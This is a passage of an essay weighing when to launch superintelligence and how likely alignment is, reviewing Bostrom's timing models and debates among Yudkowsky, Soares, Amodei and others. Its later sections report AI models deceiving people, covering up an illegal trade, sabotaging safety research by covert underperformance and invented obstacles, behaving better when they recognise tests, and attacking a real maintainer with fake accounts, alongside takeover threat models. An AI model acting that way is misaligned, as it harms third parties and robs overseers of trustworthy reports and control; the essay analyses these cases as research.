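A civilisation can still be destroyed while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces during the delay. Suppose those dangers add up to an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If we use that figure in place of m0 and treat the future after success as practically endless, the wait in the worked example is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Changing only the ethical view therefore lengthens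 the wait from 9 years to 38.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. He inferred that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a selfish developer who would have waited at a 40% risk might launch once a technique lowers it to 15%.

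### Impatience, quality and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives. The table shows the best wait in three cases as he adds each one.

| What people value | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount on later years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
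| Plus life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Plus caution about gambling with one's life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years in today's terms, while the 40 years people expect anyway are worth about 18. This makes the long life less than twice as valuable as the short one, instead of 35 times as valuable, and lowers the go/no-go threshold from 97% to 44%.

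Impatience can also be a reason to launch sooner, if life after the launch would be much better. Bostrom finds that improving that life even further has a limited effect on timing, because once the gain is large enough, people mainly want the best chance of getting it.

The last row takes into account that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip that could only double their remaining years. Bostrom uses a standard formula from health economics in which the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. Under this formula, people are somewhat more careful, but they still launch at a risk of 20.6% in the middle case.

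That result depends on extending the formula far beyond the data. Researchers have fitted it to people's choices about lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody has experience of choosing between 400 years and 1,400. Some people might think a life is complete after about seventy years and that more years would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and admits it would favour a significantly later launch.

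He thinks it mistakes the miseries of old age for a limit on how much life is worth having. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their last year of life in exchange for excellent health. If people that ill still value their time so highly, healthy people of 120 probably would too. It doesn't follow that people would risk their lives at 40 for a chance of reaching 1,000.

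### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

These models assume that a year of safety research achieves the same amount whenever it happens. But Bostrom thinks research will progress fastest just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once it has been built, they can study the real system in confinement and use it to help with the research. He expects them to solve the easiest problems quickly, after which progress would slow.

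In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, by 25% over the next year, by 5% a year for five more years, and by 2% a year after that.

If the risk is 50% today, it will be about 39% when AGI arrives. The four months of rapid progress bring it down to 27%, and the following year to 20%. That is the best time to launch, after a pause of 1.3 years. Five more years would lower the risk only to about 16%, too little to make up for the deaths and the delay.

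Bostrom then also lets people choose how soon AGI arrives. In the same scenario, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This gives up five years of slow research and raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but the good life starts five years sooner. With a starting risk of 80% or more, it is better not to hurry.

He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it at scale, when extra time would help most.

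The second half of the plan is harder to carry out than the first. Bostrom says that a leading developer could pause on its own until competitors caught up, but that the current leader is only a few months ahead. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably require rivals or governments to cooperate. If developers hurried to AGI and then couldn't pause, they would launch at 50% in this example, because they would have skipped the early research and missed the later burst. The case for hurrying therefore depends on confidence that developers could pause afterward.

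It also depends on the burst happening. Researchers would have the actual system to study, but if it were more capable than they are, it might be harder to study than the weaker systems they know. Bostrom gives reasons to expect rapid progress, but the 70% is an illustrative assumption.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to accept another, or push the work towards less careful developers. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

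Safety tests would let people respond to evidence instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first whether the risk from a new AGI is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Developers test the system each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass 80% of the time.

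Even such weak tests help. In the scenario with AGI five years away, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, repeated passes reassure people, so the launch comes two years earlier. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Criticising a different claim by Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. If it could recognise tests and behave well during them, a series of passes would give false reassurance.

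### Who can afford to wait

How long someone should want to wait depends on how long they have left to live. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left should want to wait only about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years.

Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to people who are badly off, and doing so would make the best launch date earlier. People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom finds that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

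He also warns that the launch could be postponed repeatedly. If the people in charge were always healthy and had decades left to live, each generation of them would have its own reasons to delay. Competition would probably prevent this today, but it might not restrain a single dominant developer or an international body.

People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that such preferences roughly cancel out. This is plausible among people alive today, but if they also care about people who don't exist yet, those people have no preferences that could offset theirs.

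### When the gain is wealth

Bostrom's case for speed rests mainly on medicine. Jones, the growth economist discussed above, studied a similar gamble in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner who wants to maximise total welfare chooses how many years to run the AI. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

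A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in that year, and that a single gamble would either make everyone richer or kill everyone. The table gives the highest risk of death worth taking.

| Value of getting richer | Everyone 10 times richer | Everyone 1,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income adds as much as the last | 28% | 54% |
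| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 13% | 14% |

In the second row, no amount of wealth can justify a risk much above 14%, because a person who already has a comfortable house and enough to eat would gain little from a mansion and lose everything by dying.

Extra years of life are different because they give people more time to enjoy what they have. If the gamble also doubled everyone's lifespan, the highest acceptable risk in the second row would rise to about 57%. Jones likewise found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Someone who hopes mainly for abundance therefore has a much weaker reason to hurry than someone who hopes to escape ageing.

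### Do people care only about the living?

Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) defends putting living people first. He favours accelerating AI largely because he expects it to bring faster medical progress, far greater prosperity and a wider variety of products to billions of people alive today. When people have asked him why he doesn't focus on the next few billion years instead, he has answered that, in his experience, this question almost never comes up outside debates about AI.

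He is right that voters choosing a health policy don't ask how it will affect distant galaxies. But few health policies could end the human race, so we can't learn much from ordinary decisions about how much people would mind extinction. His argument also depends on a low estimate of the risk. In Bostrom's model, people who care only about the living should still wait years if the risk is high and research is reducing it.

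Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly attacked its ethics. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that it measures only the length and quality of people's lives, when existing people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Häggström makes a similar complaint. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would think it bizarre to be asked.

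Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This goes a little too far, because even the go/no-go model requires about a 3% chance of success, and no alchemist had that good a chance of achieving immortality. But his argument does show that the model places no value on what later generations would have lost.

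Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka objected that governments plan decades or centuries ahead on climate policy and nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend far less on these than on the present population, and leave large debts to their successors.

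Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Such evidence suggests that most people care less about future generations than about themselves and their families. It doesn't suggest that they care nothing about future generations, and a little concern is enough to change the result.

One commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect all future generations. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own lives would do best to wait eight months, and could expect 1,120 more years of life. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait eleven years and still expect about 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction from 19% to about 6%.

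This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the paper to argue for haste. People alive today often gain only modestly from launching AGI on the date that is best for them rather than much later, while the later launch is far safer. So someone can give their interests most of the weight and still favour a long delay.

The surgery analogy has a related weakness. Every person alive today has a fatal condition, but humanity doesn't, since new people replace those who die. If the patient is humanity, the operation endangers something that might otherwise have lasted for a very long time.

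### What the 97% figure means

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone dies. A LessWrong commenter used this to test the go/no-go model. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone gives the same life expectancy as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second launch, yet the first seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

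Bostrom answered that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and people's reluctance to gamble, so he went on to more complicated models. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people would object to such unequal outcomes.

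The reply is about the 97% figure, but the comparison also applies at lower risks. Under the more cautious model, launching is still worthwhile at a risk of about 20% in the middle case above. As a share of the world's population, 20% is over 1.6 billion people.

Häggström complains that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching immediately at a risk of 95%. They do, but in the model that counts only years of life, this happens when research makes no progress. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

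The models also leave out fates worse than death. A commenter, cousin_it, argued that developers might align superintelligence only with a few powerful people, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula can't represent this outcome because it requires life after the launch to have positive quality. He notes that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of misalignment, but it is a good reason only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

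### Who consents to the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but Bostrom never discusses consent, which Häggström finds shockingly elitist. Häggström concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery analogy puts a utilitarian planner in charge of deciding when to operate.

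Bostrom told Kulveit that an analysis of the risks can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from them. He also thinks the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might nudge it.

He is right that calculating the best date doesn't settle who should choose it. But the calculation averages over people who want different things. A healthy 25-year-old who would never accept a 19% risk of death has to undergo the operation anyway, because it suits people on average. Doctors normally aren't allowed to operate on one patient to benefit others.

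A defender of speed can reply that people who die during a delay haven't consented to wait. The strength of this reply depends on whether delay harms them or only fails to help them. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure hasn't harmed the patients who needed it. A government that forbids the research is closer to someone who stops a surgeon from operating, and dying patients could reasonably hold it responsible. Still, most people think it worse to expose someone to a new danger than to withhold an uncertain cure. A majority vote would at least let both those who might die waiting and those who would be endangered be heard.

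Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "deniability clause" that would let him disown reckless conclusions as mere results of an assumption. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and forget the qualifications. Bostrom admitted this was plausible and said he had no special talent for staying on message. The paper states its assumptions at the start, but later calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if future generations don't count.

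### Would longer lives follow quickly?

The models assume that the risk of death drops on the day of a successful launch. Earlier evidence on clinical trials and slow institutions makes this unlikely. For similar reasons, Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths.

A delay of this kind has little effect on the best launch date. If the treatments arrived twenty years after the launch, the best wait in the worked example would rise only from 9.4 years to 9.5, because the twenty years would follow the launch whatever date people chose.

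The eventual lifespan matters more. If people lived to 150, as Amodei forecasts, a typical person alive today would have roughly 117 years left instead of 1,400. The go/no-go threshold would be 66%, and the best wait in the example would be 13 years. Access to treatment also matters. If only a tenth of people ever received treatments that gave them 1,400 years, the average person would have 176 years left and the threshold would be 77%, but nine in ten people would bear the risk without gaining any extra life.

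Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will greatly extend lives in the next few decades. Bostrom does consider a case where deaths fall sharply before superintelligence is launched, and finds that people should then wait longer. In the comments, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for existing people, but said it had been slow so far and hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

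If such medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best wait in the worked example would grow from 9 years to 15. This gives people who care only about the living a reason to support the kind of specialised medical AI Suleyman proposes. It could save some people who would otherwise die waiting, and everyone else could then wait longer for a safer AGI.

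## How likely is it that AGI would be aligned?

Bostrom's launch dates depend on the starting risk, and people who have studied that risk put it anywhere from 1% to more than 90%. The high figure, from *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), is its research leaders' estimate of the chance of human extinction if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The low figure comes from *AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They called extinction from AI "a tail risk worth considering", according to a critical post, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

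Both figures are estimates, and they are only as good as the arguments behind them. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can count how often one turns out well.

### The case for expecting misalignment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the pessimists' case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start with how developers make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that a model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure gives the model an example, checks its answer and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely, then repeats this billions of times. Developers choose the examples and the procedure, but nobody designs the mechanism that results. Biologists can't predict a person's behaviour from their DNA, and Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers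 know even less about how weights produce a model's behaviour.

Training selects for behaviour but doesn't determine the aim behind it. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever its users express approval. An AI that cares about its users will score well, and so will one that cares only about expressions of approval, because in training the easiest way to get approval is to be helpful. But once the second AI gains more power over its surroundings, it might discover, in AI Frontiers' example, that drugging people is a better way to make them express happiness.

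The book's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. For a long time, that taste led people to energy-rich food. Then they invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Soares told Clearer Thinking that a difference that was small in the original environment became large once technology advanced, and he expects AI's current helpfulness to fail in a similar way.

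A strange aim would matter little in a system that gave up easily, but developers want AI that can finish long projects. MIRI argues that this takes persistence as well as skill, because the system has to keep finding ways round obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files from a server that the testers had forgotten to start. The model found a way to start the server and completed the task.

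Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more money, computers and influence, and worse if people switch it off or retrain it to pursue something else. MIRI concludes that a misaligned superintelligence would try to take control and would probably wipe people out in the process, even if it didn't hate them.

Engineers normally correct mistakes by trial and error, but MIRI thinks they would have to align superintelligence on "the first critical try". All their tests would take place before the AI could overpower them, and its alignment would have to last afterwards. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it could overpower them. MIRI compares the tests to judging whether candidates would abuse high office by watching them play a board game.

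A failed takeover attempt might give developers a warning. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* grants that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected more powerful AIs to follow. But surviving that attempt wouldn't show developers how a later system would behave when it was almost sure to succeed.

The argument for catastrophe has three steps: training leaves the AI with bad aims, those aims lead it to seek power at people's expense, and it succeeds before anyone can correct it. For catastrophe to be 90% likely, each step has to be about 97% likely, given the ones before. If each is 80% likely, the chance of catastrophe is about 50%, and if each is 22% likely, it is about 1%, which is Belrose and Pope's estimate.

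The step about aims looks the weakest. MIRI compares the possible aims to lottery tickets, most of which lose. This would be convincing if training picked an aim at random, but most of the training material comes from people, and developers choose it to favour some aims over others. Evolution couldn't prepare human tastes for sucralose before it existed, and MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Like evolution, though, developers can't train for every situation that will matter, because they can't put a real opportunity to take over the world into the training data.

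### The case for expecting alignment

According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, the pessimists' central claim is that nobody can predict what AI will do once it is much more powerful than it was in training. Optimists answer that developers can learn and change a lot about a system before it becomes that powerful.

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and to do this well it has to learn what people mean by kindness, honesty and theft. Later training then only has to get the model to act on these concepts. The blogger agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, thinks this is fairly easy and describes today's models as "really nice and somewhat naive". Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current models "pretty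 well aligned".

Pessimists don't deny that models understand human values, but MIRI argues that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having those values, much as a fraudster can pass an exam in business ethics.

Developers can also do things to an AI that nobody can do to a child or an employee. They control everything it experiences and decide exactly what to reward. They can copy it, try an experiment, restore the original and try another. Belrose and Pope also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to betray people, because training can improve performance by reusing the circuits that hold the plan.

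*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* objects that human brains keep learning too, yet a person can harbour a secret desire for years. In the comments, Belrose asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire. Belrose also thought that Pope and Belrose's argument would hold for almost any AI whose developers could adjust its network directly, not only for language models. But the AI that pessimists fear behaves well in training because it is waiting for an opportunity. If that plan helps it score well, training would not tend to remove it.

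Access to the weights also doesn't mean that anyone understands them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted its focus from fully explaining models to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary defence.

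Partial understanding can still help. agarriga describes an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a detector to recognise lies from a model's internal activity, then used it to reward honesty. The model lied 5% of the time instead of 25%. The detector kept working throughout training, although MIRI warns that penalising dangerous thoughts may only lead a model to hide them. A far more capable system might find ways round the detector.

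Optimists also expect developers to catch errors while systems are weak, and to use each generation of AI to help control the next. Belrose and Pope thought this could continue "indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability". Whether it could depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. If every generation has a 5% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of getting safely through fourteen of them is just under half. But if the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, because better AI does better checking, the chance of never failing stays at about 90%, however many generations follow.

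In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, one commenter accepts the argument if each generation can make sure the next is really aligned. Developers might manage only something weaker, such as using monitoring and other safeguards to get useful work from a system they don't trust. That could fail once the work became too difficult for people to check. Another commenter points out that while some AIs worked quickly on alignment, others would work just as quickly on more powerful systems.

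*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies for the pessimists that researchers can simulate the critical moment, but need a theory to know whether the simulation resembles the real thing. First scientific theories often fail, and if theirs did, they would have no chance to "retrain, and try again".

agarriga finds the way models misbehave reassuring. In one test, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its colleagues, then covered it up. agarriga thinks it was doing what its managers seemed to want, and cites a finding that clear instructions to misbehave raised the rate of misconduct to nearly 100%, while clear instructions not to lowered it to nearly 0%. agarriga adds that today's models aren't clever enough to hide a plot when they write out their reasoning, and that nobody has seen one plotting to take over the world. This is good evidence that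 present models don't secretly want power, but it doesn't show whether later training on longer and harder tasks would change that.

### Can anyone predict this from first principles?

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks nobody can now believe that AI will simply do as people ask, because developers have seen models deceive, cheat and, in experiments, resort to blackmail. But he also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he thinks mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He writes that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong.

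He thinks the pessimists assume that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from human writing, and that later training seems mainly to select among these. Training can also teach a model *how* to do its work, so that it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

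Amodei does accept a milder argument for worry. Models develop many kinds of odd behaviour for many reasons, and some of it will be both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, for example, or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. He therefore calls misalignment "a real risk" that isn't trivial to address, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is even probable. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

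Yudkowsky replied that it is irrelevant how many goals an AI has, as thezvi reports in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Pessimists talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because that example is easier to explain. An AI that wanted a hundred different things would also get more of them by having more power.

This answers only half of Amodei's point, which also concerns the means an AI would use to reach its goals. Most people want things that money could buy but wouldn't rob a bank to get them. If training can give an AI lasting scruples, it needn't seize power just because power would be useful. thezvi expects an AI's psychological complexity to diminish as it becomes more capable, but so far this too is a prediction from theory.

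Häggström complains that Amodei is appealing to his own authority. He writes that if Amodei's years in the laboratory have taught him why the theory will turn out wrong in humanity's favour, Amodei should explain the concrete reasoning to everyone. Amodei's remarks about personas are a start, but they describe present models, and pessimists worry mainly about much stronger ones.

In thezvi's account, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that Amodei's essay considers only modest gains in capability. Amodei imagines a country of geniuses and asks what it might do to the world, but such a country would also improve AI. Amodei himself writes that AI may be building its successors without human help within a year or two. If so, developers could soon face systems that differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of ten years ago, and lessons from current models might no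 longer apply.

Amodei is right that a plausible story about incentives isn't a proof. But if nobody can predict how training will generalise, that also counts against his view that the odds are good. Harlan Stewart, another critic quoted by thezvi, accuses him of reversing the burden of proof, since a company ought to show that its project won't destroy the world before asking critics to prove that it will. Ordinary engineering follows this rule, so a bridge builder can't answer a safety inspector by saying that collapses are hard to predict.

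### The evidence from 2026

The best experimental news for optimists came in May. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) used older models of Anthropic's Claude to test whether alignment training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct in fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

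These results suggest that models can learn something more general than a list of approved responses. They also show how developers could fool themselves, because a model that had merely been trained for the test scored better without behaving better elsewhere. The experiments can't show whether a system able to overpower its developers would still behave well, because none of the models tested had that ability.

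In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May results, because some methods can generalise well even if most don't. But Amodei had written in January that training at the level of character was "surprisingly powerful" and generalised well. Lindsey's remark, which comes from inside the same company, is a reason to trust that claim less.

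A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute went wrong in July when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario in which the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

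The model evidently had the human concept of harm, as optimists would expect, but the concept didn't govern its actions. agarriga's explanation may account for part of this, since a model without its usual safeguards might assume that the testers want an attack. But a decent employee would stop on learning that the victim was a real outsider. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

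The test shows that a model can pursue a task by deceiving real people, which is one of the things a more capable system would have to do to seize power. Because the safeguards were off, the test can't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use, and it isn't evidence of a wish to take over the world.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may have become better behaved, or just better at recognising tests. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because of an earlier experiment that Amodei describes. Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse. If a system were much better than people at spotting tests, its good behaviour in them would be even weaker evidence that it was aligned.

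OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) is directly relevant to the plan to have AI help with alignment. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research into making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

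The model's ethical doubts seem to have played a part. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The doubts are a little encouraging, because a model that has them has learned something from human morality. But the model didn't tell anyone about its doubts or that it was doing the work badly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

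This is a problem for agarriga's argument, which relies on models being too naive to hide what they are doing. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, although agarriga had observed that more of this training makes models better at following their developers' intentions. OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause, and one model isn't enough to establish a trend. The result shows that a later system could do alignment research badly without its developers noticing, but it doesn't show that later systems will sabotage the research.

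These findings make it hard to defend a risk estimate as low as 1%. Developers found each problem while it was still harmless, as optimists predicted, but they found some of them late, and the systems involved were much weaker than AGI would be. The findings don't support an estimate of 90% either. That figure requires near-certainty at every step, and *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that developers have at least some influence over what a model learns to care about. The evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates between these two, including fairly hopeful ones.

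### What if success is 95% likely?

Suppose an optimist concludes from the same record that AGI has a 95% chance of being aligned. If it would kill everyone in the remaining 5% of cases, the expected death toll would be more than 400 million. Even Belrose and Pope's 1% would mean over 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

Safety improvements that raise the chance of success from 95% to 96% add as much expected value as those that raise it from 40% to 41%. In Bostrom's simplest model, where a successful launch gives people another 1,400 years on average, either improvement adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive. With Amodei's lifespan of 150 years, each adds a little over one year.

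The last few percentage points may be harder to gain than the first fifty, because researchers solve the easy problems first. But the cost is small compared with the stakes. One large data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. Spending a tenth of that on alignment research would cost about 50 cents per person on Earth. If it raised the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would add about six weeks to everyone's life expectancy, even assuming Amodei's shorter lifespan. Nobody knows exactly how much this spending would improve safety, but it would be worthwhile even if the improvement were very small.

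The 95% may also depend on people continuing to work on alignment. Flying is safe partly because engineers inspect the aircraft, and an airline that dismissed its engineers because of its good safety record would soon become less safe. agarriga thinks present tools will probably be enough, but still wants developers to do "all the obvious things for alignment" and watch for signs of trouble.

Whether a 5% risk also justifies delay depends on whose interests count. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model for people alive today, but waiting is better under his earlier argument, which counts future generations in full. Both views give an optimist reason to fund alignment research, but only the second gives them much reason to wait for its results.

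## Is alignment enough, or even necessary, for a good future?

People who fund alignment research hope that its success will lead to a good future. Nate Soares of MIRI expects an extraordinarily good one. In 2022, he wrote that if people could aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, they would reach a "strong utopia", which realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. He put the probability of this at 100%, after rounding. If the superintelligence was misaligned, he saw a 90% chance of a future with hardly any conscious experience. He calls such numbers very rough.

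What people would ideally want may be far from what they want now. Yudkowsky calls these ideal wants humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had longer to grow wiser together. A medieval bishop might have come to accept gay marriage after enough reflection, but he would have been appalled to be told so. Soares therefore expects the best future to look "unrecognizably alien" to people today.

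His claim is close to being true by definition. One reader complained that he was asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Such a machine could still fail, so the claim has some content, but nearly all the difficulty lies in building the machine.

Most alignment work has a more modest aim. Companies mainly train models to do what users ask and to refuse some harmful requests. They can easily collect examples of good emails, which customers will pay for, but nobody has a data set of just societies. An AGI that did every task honestly and well would be aligned in this sense, but whoever set its tasks would still decide the direction of civilisation. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would also find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

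### A small target

In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still lose most of the future's potential value. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, call a future a "eutopia" if it is at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best.

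These percentages are defined through gambles. A future is half as good as the best if having it for certain is worth the same as a coin flip between the best future and extinction. So anyone who rates a pleasant future at 10% must think an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They add that taking such a gamble with other people's lives could be wrong even if it had the higher value.

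They test the idea on a "common-sense utopia" much like the one that AGI optimists describe. A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives on Earth and beyond. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended and nature has recovered. This future could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice:

- It might be far too small, if the happiness of people in other galaxies would have counted just as much.
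- Its comfort might depend on vast numbers of digital minds that people own and treat as software.
- It might have banned the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.
- It might have misunderstood what makes a life go well, and filled planets with simple bliss when friendship and knowledge mattered more, or the reverse.

History gives some support to this worry, because slave-owning societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery. Today, people with very different moral views think a catastrophe is under way, but they disagree about which one. Some point to the tens of billions of animals on factory farms, others to more than 70 million abortions a year, and others to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

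A single flaw could do so much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors rather than a sum. Suppose that five things matter, such as happiness, freedom, variety, fairness and the treatment of digital minds, and that a civilisation scores 80% on each. Its average score is 80%, but its value is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

or about a third of the maximum. To reach 90%, it would have to score about 98% on every factor. A civilisation that scored zero on one factor would be worth nothing, however well it did on the others.

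MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version in which each of the five scores is a random number between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth only 3% of the maximum, and fewer than one in a thousand is worth more than half. But this assumes that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be good at fairness and freedom. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average would be 17%, and about one future in eight would be worth more than half. The real figure presumably lies between these extremes. The model therefore shows that a good average score can hide a large loss, but it can't tell us the size of that loss.

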